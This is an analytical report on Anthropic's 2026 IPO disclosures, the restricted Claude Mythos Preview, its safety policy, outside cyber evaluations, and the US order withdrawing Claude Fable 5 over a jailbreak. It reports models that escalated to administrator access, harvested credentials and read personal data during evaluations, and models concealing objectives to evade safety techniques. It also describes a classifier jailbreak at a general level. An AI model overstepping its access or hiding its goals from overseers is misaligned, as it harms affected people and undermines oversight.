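In the same few weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that AI was advancing too fast. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, an Anthropic paper called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" across countries, while Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international body with the power to slow frontier development. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. Neither company answered The Next Web's questions about the apparent contradiction.

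The article said the companies might sincerely want rules that also bound their competitors, but noted that publishing a policy paper requires no sacrifice. Both points seem fair. A company can want a shared limit and still race until one exists, so filing for an IPO doesn't prove that its warnings were false. But a call for everyone to slow down is weak evidence that a company would slow down alone, to its own disadvantage.

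Anthropic went public first. It filed its registration statement publicly on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

OpenAI is still private, so the public can't yet compare what the two companies tell investors about their models. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. In late October Parekh (2026), in *AI*, still expected the listing in 2027. The public will be able to make the comparison before any shares are sold, because a company must publish its registration statement and all its confidential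 drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains.

### Capability claims in a prospectus

Anthropic's filing has an unusually long section on risk factors, where a company lists what could go wrong for people who buy its shares. The section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

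No regulator has checked these words against the models. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Anthropic's incentive to be accurate comes from its legal liability for what the prospectus says. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, points out that Anthropic had long been able to discuss existential risk as part of its brand with little consequence, whereas risk factors are legal representations to people deciding whether to buy the stock.

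A prospectus may include warnings that aren't sincere predictions, because a company may be sued if a danger it left out materialises but loses little by listing too many. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. When Anthropic writes that AI systems "could" do something terrible, that is therefore poor evidence of how likely the company thinks it is.

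Statements about what has already happened deserve more weight, because they can turn out to be false. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help malicious actors seeking chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. Anthropic had been less sure about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Investors could sue over the claim in the prospectus, though they still have to take Anthropic's word for the tests behind it.

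Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It conceded that people had already got around its safeguards against misuse and might do so again.

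Anthropic also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research, so misaligned behaviour inside the company could undermine that work. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, in part by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Investors have therefore been told that the company's later reports about its models may become less reliable.

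Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that Anthropic used the filing to play down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, in order to look like a normal company. The wording partly supports this. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised" inside the organisation and elsewhere that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers do not take proper care. Investors would learn much more from the estimate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

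A prospectus also serves a narrow purpose. Its risk section covers events that could harm the company's reputation, business or finances, so it includes harm to other people mainly because that harm might also affect shareholders. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argued for a second document about risks to everyone else. Securities disclosure does not replace such a document, even when it happens to reveal something the public wanted to know about a model.

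### How shareholders respond to delay

Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities may advance "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Shareholders who cared only about returns might push it to release models before those measures are ready, and the company has designed its governance to limit what such shareholders can do.

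Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders own a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Public investors therefore cannot outvote that company, but they can sell their shares, and a falling price would hurt employees who own stock and make it more expensive to raise money.

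Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's legal status might lead some investors to discount the shares. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that they closed their first day of trading at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows. Investors were clearly willing to buy shares in a company with this status, though the price might have been higher still for an ordinary corporation.

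The first test involving a delay came on 30 November, eleven days after the debut, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened.

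A single opening price does not show why investors bought, so it is not evidence that they reward caution. A six-week delay in training takes no existing product off sale, and shareholders may have thought it too short to matter. They may also have taken it as a sign of strength. Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, some experts thought them overblown, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. But slowing down amid such rumours can still suggest that a developer has something remarkable. OpenAI's delay of Astra offers no comparison, because OpenAI has no publicly traded shares.

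Investors have shown more concern about growth. Before the listing, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% higher than three months earlier but less than many had hoped. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the news lowered the company's value by about 4%. He attributed the weak quarter partly to competition from better models, including Astra. A safety delay long enough to let a rival take customers would combine both problems, and Anthropic's shareholders have not yet faced one. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged them to find out whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target.

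## Claude Mythos Preview: a model held back from general release

On 7 April 2026, eight weeks before it submitted its first paperwork for a share sale, Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on general sale. It also published a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not putting on general sale. The *System Card* (2026) gives the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws as the main reason for the decision.

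Anthropic gave only selected partners access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

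Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release to give defenders a head start. It expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to reach the same level soon. That expectation was reasonable, because the model's hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, which Anthropic's competitors also do. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks.

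Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release but not from its own staff, who had wide access from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before giving them access, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage the company's systems, a kind of review it had not held before. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that by April staff were using the model heavily, including for research and model training.

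### The results Anthropic reported

Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, scored 0.67. The gap may be smaller than it looked in April, because Anthropic reported a score of 0.74 for Opus 4.6 in a later system card. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges on every attempt, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer learn much from the test.

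The difference was larger when the models had to turn a flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 had done this with flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. In a formal test that Anthropic built from the same flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded reliably and used four separate bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so it did not show that the model could break into a Firefox user's computer.

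Anthropic also reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described a few that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

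Most of the flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. For many of them, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, and promised to release the document once a fix was in place. Anyone can then recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had the details in April. This is a sensible way to make a claim that can be checked later, but outsiders cannot tell from a hash whether the flaw is real or serious until Anthropic releases the document.

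### What RSP 3.0 required

The third version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), took effect on 24 February, the same day that staff got wide access to Mythos Preview. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had to decide whether each model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level", so its system cards focused on whether tests could place a model above or below a threshold.

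Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still sets capability thresholds and requires the company to say whether a model has crossed them. But the main document Anthropic produces under it is now a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether their benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The policy also separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from a more demanding list that it thinks the whole industry should adopt but does not promise to follow alone.

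In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI would also rather a company be honest about what it can do than make commitments it would not keep.

Anthropic applied the new policy's four thresholds to Mythos Preview as follows:

| Threshold in RSP 3.0 | Anthropic's finding |
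|---|---|
| Significant help to people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons | Hard to be confident either way; strong protections applied, leaving risk "very low but not negligible" |
| Significant help to expert-backed teams in making new weapons, with potential for harm far beyond COVID-19 | Not crossed |
| Enough access and autonomy that sabotage by the model could raise the odds of a later catastrophe | Applies, as it does to some earlier models; risk very low but higher than before |
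| Automated research | Not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model |

In RSP 3.0, Anthropic said it would treat the automated-research threshold as crossed if a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. This could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. On 2 April, five days before the announcement, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of AI progress.

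The distinction matters because AI progress compounds. Suppose more computing power and better methods together normally make training 9 times as effective each year. Two years' progress is then a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, and a model crosses the threshold only if it makes an 81-fold gain possible in one year. Researchers who each did twice as much work might fall far short of that, since they would still need computing power to test their ideas.

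Anthropic's main reason for placing Mythos Preview below the threshold was that staff who used it daily did not find it close to replacing them, particularly the senior ones. The company conceded that this judgement was hard for anyone else to examine. It revised the threshold's definition again on 8 July and admitted in that version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

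If a model crosses the automated-research threshold and Anthropic cuts important material from the public Risk Report, the company must let an independent reviewer see the full text and comment publicly. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Anthropic alone decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it was less sure of that decision with Mythos Preview than ever before.

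None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic said that its decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available "does not stem from" RSP requirements.

### Holding back a model the rules would release

The decision to hold the model back was consistent with Anthropic's policy, since a company can always be stricter than its own policy requires. The revision of 2 April had also made explicit that Anthropic could pause development whenever it thought that appropriate. But the decision shows that RSP 3.0 was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do. Someone who knew the policy and every test result would have predicted a general release with filters against weapons-related requests.

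The most obvious explanation is a gap in the RSP. Anthropic restricted the model mainly because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, for which the policy had no threshold, and revised the policy four times between April and July without adding one. OpenAI's framework does have cybersecurity levels, so OpenAI could later announce that Astra had reached one. Anthropic may have left cyberattacks out on purpose, because it reserves the RSP for the most extreme harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. For regulatory purposes it uses a lower bar, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. A serious cyberattack could do that much damage. The footnote concerned only the RSP, so other obligations may also have influenced the decision.

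Anthropic restricted the model without following a set rule, so it also had no rule for when to lift the restriction. It said that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It did not say how reliable the safeguards had to be or who would judge them. If Anthropic had released the model a month later, critics could have called that reckless, but they could not have shown that it broke a promise.

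Outsiders also had to guess why the developer held the model back. A developer might withhold a model because it is dangerous, because it is expensive to run, or because scarcity makes it attractive, and these motives can be hard to tell apart from outside. A published threshold helps by tying the decision to a finding made for a stated purpose.

Still, Anthropic gave up potential sales that its policy allowed, which is better evidence of the company's caution than compliance with a rule would have been. But this is evidence about the people making decisions in April 2026, before the company had public shareholders. A future management could follow the same policy and sell the next such model immediately.

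### Outside tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own tests. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, says the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

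This supported Anthropic's claim of a real advance, but the test had limits. The institute had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

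The early version of Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. In April, Anthropic gave Glasswing partners a stronger version. The institute tested this version too, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). No other model had completed the simulation.

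Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence and published that review on 11 June. The review distinguished exploiting a known flaw from finding a new one, two skills that Anthropic's announcement had treated as one.

Epoch AI found a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic reported some of the scores in the index and designed one of the tests, but Mythos Preview also did unusually well on the British institute's simulations and on newer tests that other models had not come close to solving.

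The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. A startup called AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is only partial evidence, because recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it in a large body of code.

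The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, had reportedly already used several AI tools, so their experience provided a better comparison. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in their code and reported four others that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. By contrast, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as equal to elite security researchers, though the model had not found any entirely new kind of flaw.

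Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That could matter a lot to a team with thousands of reports to read, but it is a narrower claim than most readers would have taken from the April announcement.

### Whether the warning was marketing

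Some people suspected from the start that Anthropic was advertising. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that the company was boasting of a powerful model nobody else could evaluate. The sceptic also asked how much people had helped the model find the flaws. Others later pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several tests and gone on sale without causing a disaster.

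Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate, since it was about to ask investors for money, but that doesn't show that it did, and the British institute had no stake in the share price. Epoch AI found that the comparison with GPT-5.5 had often used the early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On newer and harder tests, the April version scored well above GPT-5.5.

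According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, a leak forced Anthropic to confirm that the model existed and to announce it earlier than planned. This makes it less likely that the launch was carefully staged, though Anthropic still chose what to claim about the model.

Independent writers disagreed more about the size of the advance than about the restriction. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, also considered Glasswing necessary, though he thought the model was roughly on trend given its greater size and the time since earlier models. A model that is on trend can still be the first one capable of serious damage, so his two views are compatible. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been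 overstated?*, put the odds that the capabilities had been overstated at 50/50, after critics accused him of alarmism.

Later evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the model was much better than its predecessors at building attacks, but Anthropic implied a larger advance in finding flaws than the public evidence could support.

### The missing risk discussion

RSP 3.0 required Anthropic to publish an analysis of a new model's risks when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. It also required an analysis within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview, the Alignment Risk Update, on 7 April. By then its staff had used the model for 42 days, and many partners had used it for several weeks.

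*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the company had probably broken the first rule and might have broken the second. Anthropic had not defined public deployment, but in the system card it cited the first rule when explaining why it was publishing an analysis, which suggests that it thought the April release counted. That release was not open to the public either, so giving the model to Google and Microsoft weeks earlier would seem to count too.

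One commenter replied that a public deployment naturally means one the public can use, and that Anthropic might have drafted the passage in the card while it still planned a general release. Another had lost patience with this kind of defence and thought a company that did not want to be held to ambiguous promises should stop making them.

The internal rule is even harder to apply, because the 30 days began only when Anthropic "determined" that the model posed significant extra risk, and it had no deadline for doing so. Anthropic reported that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Whether that increase counts as significant is open to interpretation.

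The breach is not proven, because the ordinary meaning of "public" favours Anthropic while the company's own use of the rule favours the critics. Earlier publication would also have revealed less about the partners than the dispute suggests. Anthropic's analysis mostly covers what the model might do inside the company, such as undermining safety research, and leaves out dangers from outside use because the model was not generally available. But outsiders could have used some of its admissions sooner, including that Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. In the July version of the policy, the 30-day period still starts when Anthropic makes its determination, and Anthropic still has no deadline for making it.

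### Who got the model first

A restricted release gives its recipients an advantage over everyone else. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, described Glasswing as a programme for "a few major technology companies". That left out the 40 or so other organisations, but the companies Anthropic named were mostly very large. JPMorganChase was the only bank named. A competing bank that was not among the unnamed organisations could not scan its own systems with the model and had to hope that its software suppliers were scanning theirs.

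It made sense to begin with large companies because so many people and organisations use their operating systems, browsers and cloud services. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a small hospital benefits without needing access to the model. Partners were also supposed to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, not to build better products than their rivals. Anthropic gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, a small sum compared with $100 million in credits, and open-source maintainers could apply for access to the model.

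These arguments are weaker for software that an organisation writes for itself, because no supplier will fix it. Anthropic gradually widened access. On 2 June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the first 50 or so. In October it opened a broader scheme with three levels of access, to which qualifying security professionals could apply.

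### The release of Fable 5

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of the Mythos class that any customer could use. It released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted organisations at the same time. According to Quartz (2026), the two share the same architecture and differ mainly in their output controls. Fable 5 uses automated filters called classifiers to block answers in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 runs without some of them.

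The model Anthropic sold to the public was no weaker than the one it had withheld. On a test of complete cyberattacks, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time and Mythos Preview 29.2%, so the ability beneath Fable 5's filters had probably grown slightly since April. The case for release depended on the filters and on what defenders had done in the meantime. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, though that figure does not show how many had been repaired.

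Anthropic said that the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the new models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets past the safeguards. This was more outside testing of safeguards than Anthropic had described for Mythos Preview, but it could not rule out such a method. The US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 only a few days after customers began using it.

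## The US order to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on how the government would examine new frontier models. His administration had taken office promising not to interfere with the AI industry, and it hesitated to issue the order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

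The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The framework would let a developer ask whether an unfinished model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government systems, would decide which models counted. Officials would measure hacking ability with classified tests, so the public would not know the threshold. Section 3(c) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

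The framework did not yet exist when Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government the release date several times and that the government did not object. Three days later, the Commerce Department issued an order that took the model off the market.

### How Amazon's finding reached the government

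Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. That week, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak that got past some of the model's safeguards, and the company reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

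This account, from two people familiar with Amazon, makes the escalation look almost accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that another source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon develops its own models, but it has so much money in Anthropic that it probably had more to lose than to gain from hurting the company, which would have made its warning more credible to officials.

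The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. Officials said they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without further details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

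### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a particular company that it needs a licence for an export that would not otherwise require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, and that it does not publish them.

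The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". A Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office therefore needed a licence, as did a customer in Toronto.

Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many people also reached its models indirectly, through coding tools and office software that sent requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee using such software could also trigger the rule. The letter took effect immediately and violating it carried criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic switched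 off both models for everyone.

Anthropic could not apply the rule selectively, so the rule had the same effect as an order to withdraw the model. Officials probably expected this, since they had already asked the company to fix the model or withdraw it.

The order's legal basis was weak. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the department's letter, a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department stretched both. It appeared to treat an AI model itself as controlled technology, though earlier rules had covered only a model's weights (its trained parameters) or source code. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an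 export, although its own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had found that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Finally, it applied a regulation about a few countries to foreigners from every country.

Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, while Anthropic itself complied and negotiated.

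### The security case and Anthropic's reply

The government did not publish its evidence, so its case has to be inferred from officials' statements. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then acted reluctantly. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

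Some officials had stopped trusting Anthropic before Amazon called. According to a Washington Post account cited by Herrera and Nolan, the company widened access to Mythos that spring. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was nevertheless pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's finding may have triggered a decision that part of the government already wanted.

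Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic later tested this claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

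Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She also said AI models need to be able to help defenders with this kind of work. Moussouris does not work for Anthropic, but Anthropic gave her the report.

Whether the jailbreak was serious depends on which part of the safeguards it got past. Fable 5's filters block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of working exploits. They also block ambiguous requests and a wide margin of requests that are probably innocent. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would annoy customers. A jailbreak that only gets answers to requests within the margin bypasses a safeguard but yields little that is dangerous. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the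 end of June was of this kind.

If Anthropic's test results are right, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new. But the government could reasonably have worried more about the next jailbreak. The filters had failed in one place within days, and the model beneath them was the same one Anthropic gave only to vetted partners. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, although it thought this would take substantial resources and that its monitoring would catch attackers quickly.

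Anthropic's earlier warnings also made it harder for the company to argue that this gap in its safeguards was trivial. For two months, it had told the public that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, so officials who believed this had reason to take any gap seriously.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe deployment. It wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the order met none of those conditions. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop all new frontier releases. This seems right if officials applied the standard consistently, but they had said it concerned only Mythos-level models.

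### Whether the order was political

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they could not agree, the government told federal agencies to stop using the models and named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American business. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

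Some critics therefore thought the government was using the export controls to pursue an existing dispute with Anthropic. One, in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, suspected that officials "were not that seriously spooked by the model" and wanted to punish a company they disliked. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the controls were "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or "extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but he had been accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering and regulatory capture since the previous October.

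The critics can point out that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes, cited no specifics in its letter and relied on a novel reading of the law, all over a weakness that Anthropic said other companies' models shared. But Epoch AI's review had found that Mythos Preview was further ahead of the trend in hacking ability than GPT-5.5 was, which gave officials some reason to treat Anthropic's models differently. Within two weeks the administration was also holding back a model from OpenAI, with which it had no such feud. The feud with Anthropic probably made officials more willing to coerce the company, but they also seem to have had a real security concern.

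### The terms of Fable 5's return

Senior Anthropic engineers and researchers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, became available again before Fable 5 because the government could approve its users individually. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

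Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Anthropic redirected these to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, published when both the company and the department wanted to end the dispute. If CAISI did think this of the original safeguards, its finding weakens the technical case for the order.

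Officials accepted the new filter and a closer relationship with Anthropic, though this was much less than a model nobody could jailbreak. The company promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for testing, and report significant jailbreaks quickly.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each one on four points:

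- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Such a scale would have been useful in June, when officials and Anthropic were arguing over the word "jailbreak" without agreeing on how serious this one was. It also suits Anthropic, because by the company's account Amazon's technique let nobody do more than existing tools already allowed, and so would have scored low on the first point.

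### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

On 13 June an administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the government before release. The executive order of 2 June contained no such requirement. The official also set the level by reference to a model Anthropic had announced rather than a published threshold.

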